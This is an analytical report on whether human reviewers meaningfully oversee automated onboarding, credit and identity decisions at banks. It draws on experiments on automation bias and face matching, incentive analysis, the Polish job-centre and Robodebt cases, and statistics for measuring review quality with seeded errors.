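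According to the full report, 55% is the rate of agreement with the software's strongest recommendations, where it graded one applicant two levels above the other. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so a rate of 55% is what one would see if the professionals followed the software in one pair out of ten and chose at random in the other nine. "Largely ignored" is therefore more accurate than the abstract's wording, which suggests that a majority followed the software's advice. The advice still had some effect, since a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers allowed for the applicant's characteristics. The fair and discriminatory versions were equally influential.

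This small influence changed who was discriminated against. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. Both versions weakened the preference for women, and the discriminatory version lowered the chances of Italian applicants. That effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. Among male professionals, the discriminatory version also turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues present this reversal as general in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, but the breakdown in the full report shows a weaker effect among women. The fair version did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians.

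Bankers who decided alone picked applicants who repaid 109 points on average. Those given the discriminatory version of the advice received 110 on average, and would have received 120 if they had always followed it. According to the conference paper, the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

That conclusion fits how rarely the professionals followed the software's recommendations, but unusual features of the test limit how far it applies. The researchers had trained the software on the same applicants the professionals then judged, so its advice was probably better than a real lender could expect. The professionals never learned whether a recommendation had turned out well, so they had little reason to trust the software. Adding up numbers is also very different from repaying a mortgage. The experiment did not compare clearly right outputs with clearly wrong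 ones, so it could not measure errors of commission directly. It does show that people can reject most of a system's useful advice and still adopt some of its prejudice.

The professionals had little insight into how the software influenced them. Those who reported relying on it were no more likely to follow it than those who did not, and the professionals rated the two versions as similarly fair even though the researchers had explained the difference. A bank would therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether the software influences them.

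Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. Most were positive about using AI to process data, but doubted that it could judge an interview and thought they were better at assessing individual circumstances. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One finance professional said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that reviewers may accept a discriminatory recommendation because it seems to be company policy, rather than because they trust the software.

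### Checking faces without help

A more basic problem in cases like Haddadi's failed selfie is that most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 Australian passport officers at their desks. Students came up one at a time, and each officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph on the screen showed the student. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

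The conditions were fairly easy, since the valid photographs were only days old and the researchers chose each impostor from a small, varied group of students. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79%, about the same as the general public's 81%. The researchers found no link between accuracy and years of service in either test. The officers rarely found out when they had been wrong, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

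Software can make the remaining human task harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed participants a passport applicant and the eight most similar faces that an algorithm had found in a large passport database. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. Passport review staff were right 48.1% of the time and untrained people 47.6%. The applicant was absent from half the lists, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% but missed every applicant who was present. Seven specialist face examiners were right 69.1% of the time.

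These figures come from older software, and many of the photographs were taken almost ten years apart. A current system would find the right person more reliably. But any system that searches a large database will also return strangers who resemble that person, and a reviewer then has to tell them apart. The human confirmation that NIST requires for such matches is therefore limited by the reviewer's skill at comparing faces.

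### Seeing the software's verdict

Fysh and Bindemann tested how people judge pairs of faces when the software's verdict appears next to them. Thirty students judged 210 pairs, each labeled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were correct for 60% of pairs and wrong for 20%, and the researchers told the students to ignore the labels.

| Label | Accuracy when the faces matched | Accuracy when they did not |
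|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from "unresolved". Each student saw only three impostors with a wrong label, so the 61% figure is rough. The experiment shows that people find it hard to ignore a verdict, but it does not measure precisely how much harm a wrong verdict does.

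An algorithm influences people more when the task is difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict had more effect when the faces were masked. An old passport picture might have a similar effect, which would be bad for Haddadi because old pictures are also harder for software to match.

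A newer experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), used a far more accurate system. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, saw the system's verdict, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below what they would have achieved by always following the system.

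When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first. The relative drop was 31% for pairs shown for ten seconds and about 45% for those shown for two or five seconds. People were most easily swayed when they were unsure, switching to the system's wrong verdict in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, compared with 6.7% where they had been certain.

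Taken together, the results are more favourable to the software. Across all participants, correct verdicts from the software changed wrong answers to right ones 1,513 times, and wrong verdicts changed right answers to wrong ones 138 times, or about eleven helpful changes for every harmful one. That is a good result for a bank that wants fewer errors overall, but less reassuring for a supervisor who expects the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes.

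Participants changed their answers slightly more often under the greatest time pressure, in 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8% under the least. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found no significant effect. The faces disappeared before participants saw the verdict, so they could not look again. Bank reviewers can normally look again, which might help them resist a wrong verdict.

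### When fraud is rare

In most face-matching tests, half the pairs are mismatched, but almost all real applicants are who they claim to be. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when mismatches made up half of all pairs, but nearly 50% when they made up one in ten. People who rarely see an impostor come to expect a match. This effect is separate from automation bias, because no software was advising the participants.

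Fraud at a bank is usually much rarer than one case in ten. White and colleagues' study of candidate lists cites an estimate that one passport application in 400 was fraudulent. At that rate, 10,000 applications would include 25 frauds. If software stopped 20 of them, reviewers would have to find the other five in almost 10,000 files, or about one in 2,000. As the software improves, its remaining mistakes become rarer and reviewers can miss them more easily.

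Mueller and colleagues studied the rarity of mismatches and machine advice together. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches, first alone and then with the result of a real face recognition system. The system made no errors on these faces, and the researchers told participants it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. In one experiment, 54 people saw its similarity score, and in the next, 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

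Both groups improved by about the same amount, and their *d′* was almost identical. Nobody reached 100%, although copying the system's answers would have achieved it. The people who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the answers they gave before seeing the system's result for a pair. Apparently, they had come to expect a match after seeing a long run of "match" verdicts.

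People who saw scores changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold, while those who saw only verdicts changed theirs just as much for doubtful pairs as for clear ones. This suggests that "0.78, threshold 0.80" would serve Haddadi better than "face match failed". However, the two groups took part in separate experiments and the system was never wrong, so the comparison cannot show whether scores help reviewers catch a system's mistakes.

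### How well the remedies work

The usual remedies differ a good deal in cost and in the evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Measured result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reviewers | Students told to ignore labels were still 8 to 9 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones (Fysh and Bindemann) | Almost nothing |
| Training | Passport officers with a short course did no better than the public; specialist examiners scored 21 points above review staff (White and colleagues) | Staff time; specialists are scarce |
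| Showing a score instead of a verdict | Same ability, but less leaning towards "match" (Mueller and colleagues) | A change to the screen, and teaching staff what the score means |
| Deciding first | Accuracy still fell by 31% to 45% after a wrong verdict (Hua and colleagues) | An extra decision in every case |
| Putting more impostors in the queue | Misses fell from nearly 50% to 25% when impostors rose from one in ten to half (Papesh and Goldinger) | Many extra cases, and probably more false alarms |

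The results are not directly comparable. The studies of warnings and of deciding first had no group without the remedy, so they measured how much bias remained but not how much the remedy removed.

Warnings take little effort and are still worth using, but a bank should not rely on them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals knew that the discriminatory version of the system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one.

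The content of training seems to matter more than the amount. Almost all the passport officers had taken a course on comparing faces feature by feature, and it had no visible benefit. White and colleagues report that training with feedback on each answer has produced modest gains elsewhere. The specialist examiners did much better, but there were only seven of them, and they may have had a talent for faces to begin with. Selecting staff who are already good at matching faces could help more than training. Some passport officers scored 100% and others below 70%, and such differences tend to persist when people repeat a test. A bank could give its reviewers a short face-matching test and send cases like Haddadi's to the best performers.

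The FCA's experiment on credit decisions showed that explanations are a less certain remedy for automation bias than their popularity suggests. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study saw how each characteristic had affected the grade, but this did not make them more wary of the discriminatory version of the system.

In blind review, the reviewer decides before seeing the machine's output, which at least leaves a record of their independent judgement. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study often abandoned a correct first answer, so a bank could require a written reason for any change, or send disagreements to a second person who sees neither answer. If a separate first decision takes 30 seconds, reviewing 90,000 files a year would take another 750 hours. It may be enough to use blind review where the reviewer's own judgement is most useful, such as in face comparisons and doubtful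 name matches. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that even then, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of "match" verdicts will not be entirely independent of the software.

A firm could also never show the reviewer the algorithm's verdict and combine their two judgements statistically. Hua and colleagues cite research in which this produced better results than either the person or the algorithm alone. But a formula would then determine the outcome, and the Dutch test requires the person's assessment to determine the consequences. A review that is only one input to the formula might therefore not legally count as meaningful human involvement.

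Adding known impostors to the queue addresses the rarity effect, but it takes many of them. For every 1,000 genuine files, a bank would need about 111 seeded cases to make one file in ten an impostor, and at that rate people in the laboratory still missed nearly half of the impostors. They missed a quarter when half the cases were impostors, but matching that rate would take 1,000 seeded cases and double the workload. Reviewers who expect so many impostors would probably also stop more honest applicants. Far fewer seeded cases could still give reviewers the feedback that passport officers rarely receive.

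## Authority, time and incentives to override

A reviewer who realises that Lina Haddadi is not the woman on the sanctions list may still refuse her. Spotting the error helps Haddadi only if the reviewer has the authority and time to act on it and doesn't expect to suffer for doing so.

A reviewer has formal authority if the firm's policy allows her to override the software. She has practical authority if she can carry out an override, which requires a working button, access to the evidence and enough time. She has safe authority if the firm will not penalise her for a reasonable override, even if it turns out to be wrong. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

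A reviewer can have formal authority to override a decision but lack the practical means to do so. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change it in the system.

### When only an acceptance needs a sign-off

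Suppose Haddadi's bank lets reviewers refuse applicants on their own but requires a manager's sign-off to accept anyone the software would refuse. The manager sees only the files that a reviewer wants to accept, so when a reviewer confirms a refusal, the only person who has looked at the file could not have reversed the decision alone. The bank would struggle to show that such a reviewer meets California's test, which requires authority to make or change the decision.

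In practice, she can also refuse an applicant more easily than she can accept one. A refusal takes one click, while an acceptance takes a written case, a wait in the manager's queue and perhaps a conversation the next morning. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing, and that in high-volume work this can quietly turn a support tool into the real decision-maker.

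Whether a reviewer keeps her authority to override automated decisions in practice depends mostly on her manager. If he treats each override request as a sign of poor judgement, she will soon stop making them, even though the policy still permits them.

The bank may have good reasons for requiring the sign-off. A second check can catch a false clearance, and EU law requires senior management to approve relationships with politically exposed persons. But a wrongful refusal can also do serious harm. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. It also calls for a documented way to settle disagreements, including those between a person and a highly confident system. Following the checklist here would mean giving refusals a second review as well.

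Checking every decision twice is expensive. It would be cheaper to let reviewers accept applicants without a second approval when a specified fact settles the alert, such as a 23-year difference between exact birth dates, and to have managers examine a sample of refusals.

### What a mistake costs the reviewer

If the bank accepts a criminal as a customer, it may face a fine, and the file shows who approved the account. Personal liability is mainly a risk for senior compliance staff. In 2014, for example, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, who settled for $250,000 in 2017. An ordinary reviewer is more likely to fear a reprimand or losing her job, but she takes instructions from senior staff who risk personal liability.

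If the bank refuses an honest applicant, it usually never finds out, so the reviewer rarely suffers at all.

The effect on a purely self-interested reviewer is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant is a criminal, *B* the cost to the reviewer of accepting a criminal, and *A* the cost to her of refusing an honest person. She accepts when

*pB* < (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently *p* < *A*/(*A* + *B*)

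If *B* is 99 times *A*, she refuses anyone she thinks has more than a 1% chance of being a criminal. If wrongful refusals cost her nothing, she refuses whenever she has any doubt. Now add the trouble of obtaining a sign-off, *S*, to the cost of accepting:

*pB* + *S* < (1 − *p*)*A*

When *S* is larger than *A*, she refuses even if *p* is zero, so the paperwork alone can give her enough reason to turn away someone she knows to be honest.

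Most reviewers presumably care about applicants and about doing their job well, so the formula exaggerates, but it still shows why review can become one-sided. A nervous reviewer will readily turn a proposed acceptance into a refusal but leave proposed refusals alone, so she will change very little if the bank sends her only proposed refusals.

Few figures show how many individuals banks wrongly refuse, and the better evidence concerns whole groups. In 2022 the European Banking Authority warned that unwarranted de-risking was cutting off legitimate customers, including asylum seekers and non-profit organisations. Most of the national authorities it consulted for its 2025 opinion were more optimistic, but they might not hear about reviewers who refuse one doubtful applicant at a time.

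Complaints reveal some of these cases, but an applicant must know what to complain about. Sergio Ramirez learned of his false sanctions alert because the car dealer told him. People legally resident in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, which a refused applicant can seek to enforce. However, a bank must refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules, and an overcautious reviewer can cite those rules to justify a refusal.

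### The Polish job centres

Agreeing with the software can also be safer for the reviewer than overriding it, whichever way the decision goes. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Client advisers had formal authority to change a person's category.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, the advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded any change, and advisers rarely went against the result because they feared punishment for errors. One adviser from the pilot recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

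The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same tool, traces the quality of oversight to policy, the organisation, professional norms and technology, whereas earlier research had focused on the reviewer's cognitive limits. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government agreed to scrap the system after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

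An adviser could cite the algorithm if she left a wrong category in place, but had only her own judgement to cite if she changed a correct one. In a bank, when the software recommends accepting a customer, this incentive to agree partly offsets the reviewer's fear of letting in a criminal. When it recommends refusal, as it does for Haddadi, both pressures lead the reviewer to confirm.

Firms need to record overrides to learn from them, but the Polish staff feared having to justify every correction. A bank could reduce that fear by requiring a short reason for confirmations as well as overrides, and by auditing both.

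### What lending staff can change

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which comes from Germany, is the most detailed study of these pressures in finance. It examined consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Most of the researchers work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. They began with published material, then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, and finally conducted 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees came from lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial supervisor BaFin. After each round, the researchers refined a model of who does what in a lending decision and looked for factors that influence the people involved.

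The lenders' software gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), these staff have no decision-making authority when the data are clear, except in special cases. An applicant with a red light may therefore speak to a sympathetic employee who cannot help. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider additional criteria and decide largely independently of the recommendation.

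Staff sometimes bypass the software. One interviewee described parents on parental leave who got a mortgage after a colleague agreed to process the application manually. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily have covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Human judgement can also hurt applicants. An adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department rejected a sound business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted.

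Züger and colleagues identified seven factors at the level of the staff and seven more in the technology, besides outside pressures such as staff shortages and the law. Several of them affect whether a reviewer uses her authority:

- **Latitude.** An analyst may reassess the case from scratch or merely follow the recommendation.
- **Incentives.** Someone whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than someone whose bonus depends on the volume of loans.
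- **Error culture.** Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may study a case for longer but be less willing to depart from the recommendation.
- **View of the profession.** Some staff considered human expertise superior, while others deferred to what they saw as a more objective system.
- **Understanding of the system.** Some staff called the software AI, although managers explained that it followed simple rules.

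Incentives can lead reviewers to approve applicants as well as refuse them. For example, a lender that pays its staff by loan volume can push them to accept people who cannot afford the debt. Technical factors also affect review, including whether the software can hand over a doubtful case to a reviewer and whether the firm documents and corrects its errors.

The study is limited because it relies on experts' accounts of their work, and experts have some reason to emphasise the value of their own judgement. The researchers also did not measure how much each factor changes decisions, and they studied lending rather than sanctions or identity checks.

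### What the person is there to do

The German researchers started from a list of roles in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The three American legal scholars argue that lawmakers often require a person to be involved without specifying that person's role. They list nine possible roles, which can overlap. The onboarding examples in the table are new.

| Role | Purpose | Example at onboarding |
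|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, poor fit with the circumstances, or bias | Notice that two birth dates rule out a match |
| Resilience | Take over from or stop a failing system | Check passports while the software is down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Explain why the evidence supports a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Listen to the applicant |
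| Accountability | Take liability or censure | Sign the file |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof of action, or represent human values | Let the bank report that a person is involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold refusals until the next day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep doing a check that software could do |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Help an applicant enter an unusual income |

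The abstract of the lending study lists two additional roles, but the results section describes one new role and a broader version of an existing one. The new role is handling special cases, where staff recognise that an application does not fit the software and process it another way, as with the parents on leave. The existing role is resilience. Crootof and colleagues used it to mean handling breakdowns and emergencies, and Züger and colleagues broaden it to include software that works properly but passes an uncertain case to a person, as with the yellow light.

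Both additions are useful for onboarding, where many referred cases are merely uncertain, but they require different powers. A yellow light gives the analyst a decision to make, while someone who handles special cases must be able to take over a file that the software has not marked as uncertain. Haddadi needs the second kind of reviewer, because the bank's software has recommended refusal and has not marked the case as uncertain.

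A reviewer needs formal, practical and safe authority to correct errors. She needs none of them to take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed or managed it.

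One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water. Operators relied on readings that wrongly suggested there was too much, and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Early headlines blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse, but others had created the conditions for their mistake.

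Suppose a bank's software passes a forged passport, a reviewer spends a few minutes on the file and approves it, and the customer launders money. The log contains the reviewer's name, but probably not the name of whoever chose the threshold, bought the document checker or decided how many files she should finish that day.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says firms should look for the root cause of a failure before blaming the operator. If an operator misses one of many alerts, for instance, the firm should ask why there were so many.

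This does not excuse a reviewer who never opens the files. The Dutch draft warns against punishing reviewers for mistakes but accepts that wrong decisions may have consequences for them, which is slightly awkward. A fair way to reconcile the two would be to judge a decision by what the reviewer could reasonably have known and done at the time. The bank could hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring two different birth dates in a file, but if the file omitted them, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed it.

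### Six minutes a case

A bank's staffing plan reveals a good deal about practical authority. Suppose software refers 12,000 cases a month to ten reviewers, each of whom works 20 days and spends six hours a day on reviews:

10 × 20 × 6 × 60 = 72,000 minutes

72,000 ÷ 12,000 = 6 minutes per case

When two reviewers are away all month, the average falls to 4.8 minutes. Haddadi's file would take longer than either figure, even with a well-organised case file. These times are also invented:

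| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the recommendation and the reasons for it | 1 |
| Compare the sanctions entry with the passport and close the alert | 3 |
| Look at the selfie, the old picture and the liveness result | 1 |
| Send the pictures to a trained face examiner with a note | 2 |
| Read the examiner's answer and record a reasoned decision | 3 |
| Request the manager's sign-off and answer questions | 4 |
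| **Total** | **14** |

Confirming the refusal would take about one minute.

An average of six minutes per case can still be enough if most cases are easy and reviewers can divide their time as they see fit. If an easy case takes three minutes and a hard one takes 14, the team can keep up as long as no more than 27% of cases are hard. If hard cases didn't need the sign-off, they would take ten minutes and the limit would rise to 43%. Above the limit, the bank must accept a backlog, hire more people or expect hurried decisions. Hurrying also makes it harder for reviewers to go against the software, as Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment showed.

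The bank could also give reviewers more time without hiring. If adding birth dates to its name matching removed 3,000 false alerts a month, the same team would have eight minutes per case.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests measuring how long reviewers usually take and comparing that with what is at stake in the decision. It warns about a culture of efficiency in which staff must complete a minimum number of cases a day. Reviewers who work carefully risk missing such a quota. The EDPS checklist instead calls for a maximum workload per shift, which limits what managers can demand of reviewers. It also calls for no other duties during oversight work, and for breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

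### Targets and outsourced teams

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how performance targets can make human review nominal. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

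A bank that counts the cases each reviewer closes can make the same mistake without telling staff to refuse people. Confirming Haddadi's refusal closes her case immediately, while referring it to a face examiner leaves it open. The bank could keep referrals from hurting a reviewer's statistics by counting them as completed work and excluding the waiting time.

When a firm outsources reviews, meeting a target can become a condition of payment. Suppose a contractor earns €2 per case and pays €20 an hour for labour, so that it breaks even at six minutes per case. It earns about €1.67 on a one-minute refusal and loses about €1.33 on a ten-minute investigation. If the contract also penalises it for accepting criminals but not for refusing honest applicants, it has two financial reasons to prefer refusals. Paying by the hour, or paying more for difficult cases, would remove the incentive to refuse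 quickly rather than investigate.

The firm that hires the contractor may also want a particular result. In an example from the Dutch draft, an intermediary handles claims for insurers, which save money by paying out less. The intermediary tells both the designers of the algorithm and the human reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. These reviewers may have enough time and a working override button, but they lack the authority to use it safely in customers' favour.

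In one fairly extreme case, contractors for social media companies employ people to judge posts flagged by software, often within seconds and for low pay. Research quoted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that these workers seem to be involved partly to suggest "human agency when there is actually very little". Compliance contractors may well offer better conditions, but a bank should find out how much time and discretion the contractors' staff have.

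Once the EU's ban on outsourcing the final decision applies in July 2027, someone at the bank will have to decide on each recommendation from a contractor's reviewers. An employee who handles 300 recommendations in six hours has 72 seconds for each. She may rubber-stamp the reviewers' work, while they assume that the bank will catch their mistakes.

DLA Piper notes that the firm using a system controls who reviews its results, how much time they have and how their productivity is measured. When reviewers work for a contractor, the bank has to put those conditions in the contract. It should also give reviewers a direct way to report a recurring fault. The EDPS recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system without reprisal when they suspect such a fault. A contractor's employee who has seen 50 false matches caused by the same sanctions entry may be the first to notice the problem,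 but she cannot fix it if she can only accept or refuse the next applicant.

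## How to measure whether review changes decisions

The easiest measure for a bank to collect is its override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers overturn. ADGM's *Data subject rights* (2025), guidance from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft treats the rate only as a starting point for investigation. This caution is justified because a good reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate.

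### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose a share *e* of the software's outputs are wrong. Reviewers overturn a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. The override rate is then:

*O* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

If the only choices are to accept or refuse, the share of decisions that are wrong after review is:

*R* = *e*·(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*

For software that is wrong 5% of the time, this gives:

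| | Wrong outputs overturned, *h* | Right outputs overturned, *f* | Override rate, *O* | Wrong decisions after review, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Careful reviewer | 80% | 1% | 4.95% | 1.95% |
| Reviewer who overturns 5% at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

In 10,000 cases, the two reviewers differ by only five overrides, but the careful reviewer leaves 195 wrong decisions and the random reviewer leaves 950, nearly twice as many as the software would have made alone. The bank sees *O* but cannot work out *e*, *h* and *f* from it alone.

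An override rate near zero can also occur when review is meaningful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human and machine checks in software development, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is true only if the reviewer has seen enough cases. With an error rate of 5%, 500 cases would contain about 25 errors, so zero overrides would give good reason to doubt the review. With an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that 500 cases contain no errors at all.

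When software is very accurate, even a careful reviewer can add more errors than she removes. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer in the table overturns 1% of the right ones, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 0.1% to about 1%. She reduces the number of errors only if *e* is above *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is 1.2% for her. She might still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

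For the same reason, a bank should not set a target for overrides, since reviewers could meet it by overturning files at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a qualitative review of cases. To estimate *h* and *f*, the bank needs cases where it knows the right answer.

### Planting known errors

The most direct method is to put seeded cases, which contain a known error, into the review queue. The Dutch draft calls this "mystery shopping", in which the organisation regularly introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers detect them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also lists mystery shopping as an option.

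Haddadi's bank could invent an applicant whose name resembles a sanctions entry but whose birth date rules out a match, and have the software recommend refusal. It could invent another whose passport has been altered, and have the software recommend acceptance. The share of such errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of *h*.

An error can go uncorrected for several reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists how easy the error is to detect, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. A reviewer might notice that the birth dates differ but give up on getting the manager's sign-off. The bank should therefore follow each seeded case to its final result, then ask what the reviewer noticed.

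Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray systems sometimes insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, which is called threat image projection. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and immediately learns whether the item was a test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a test item into 2.9% of images.

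The researchers also had results from almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in their score, the odds of finding the real item rose by almost half. Firms can therefore use planted errors to distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

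They are less reliable as an estimate of how many real errors reviewers catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the projected ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used 83 screeners and 600 images to test whether projected items are easier to find because some look fake, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that such flaws raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Easy images mattered much more, since leaving out the uncluttered bags lowered the rate by about ten points.

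If a bank plants only obvious errors, such as a 60-year difference in birth dates, it could overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. Planted errors can also overstate how well automated checks work. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks on a database tool stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the tool had actually produced. It would be better to base planted errors on the bank's past mistakes, with the personal details changed, and to vary their difficulty.

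The airport data also had no usable record of false alarms, so they measured *h* but not *f*. If a bank plants only wrong refusals, a reviewer can get a perfect score by accepting everyone. The bank should therefore also plant correct refusals, along with both correct and incorrect acceptances.

Seeded cases can also help the bank plan shifts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, cites a study of projected images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A bank could compare how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

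### How many seeded cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. A different 60 cases would probably have given a somewhat different result. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, a common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives a range of about 68% to 88%. The bank can be fairly confident that its reviewers catch more than half of such errors, but it cannot tell whether they miss one in eight or nearly one in three.

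Comparing two teams takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each team needs roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| True catch rates | Seeded errors per team |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

A quarterly test can show that one team is much worse than another, but most banks will never be able to rank teams that differ by five points.

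Rare types of error have the same problem. If the 60 cases are split evenly among six types, such as altered passports and wrong sanctions matches, there are only ten of each. If reviewers catch eight of the ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. The bank could combine results from several quarters, or concentrate on the two or three types that would do the most damage. Even when reviewers catch all *n* errors in a test, their true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Reviewers who catch 30 out of 30 might still miss one error in ten.

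These formulas assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. If five reviewers each handle 12 seeded cases, one weak reviewer can account for most of the misses. The bank can allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer and *ρ* measures how similar each reviewer's results are to one another. With *m* = 12 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 60 cases give about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62% to 91%. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with planted defects, two apparent improvements had *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.019. Grouping related cases raised these to 0.0625 and 0.109, so neither improvement was still statistically significant.

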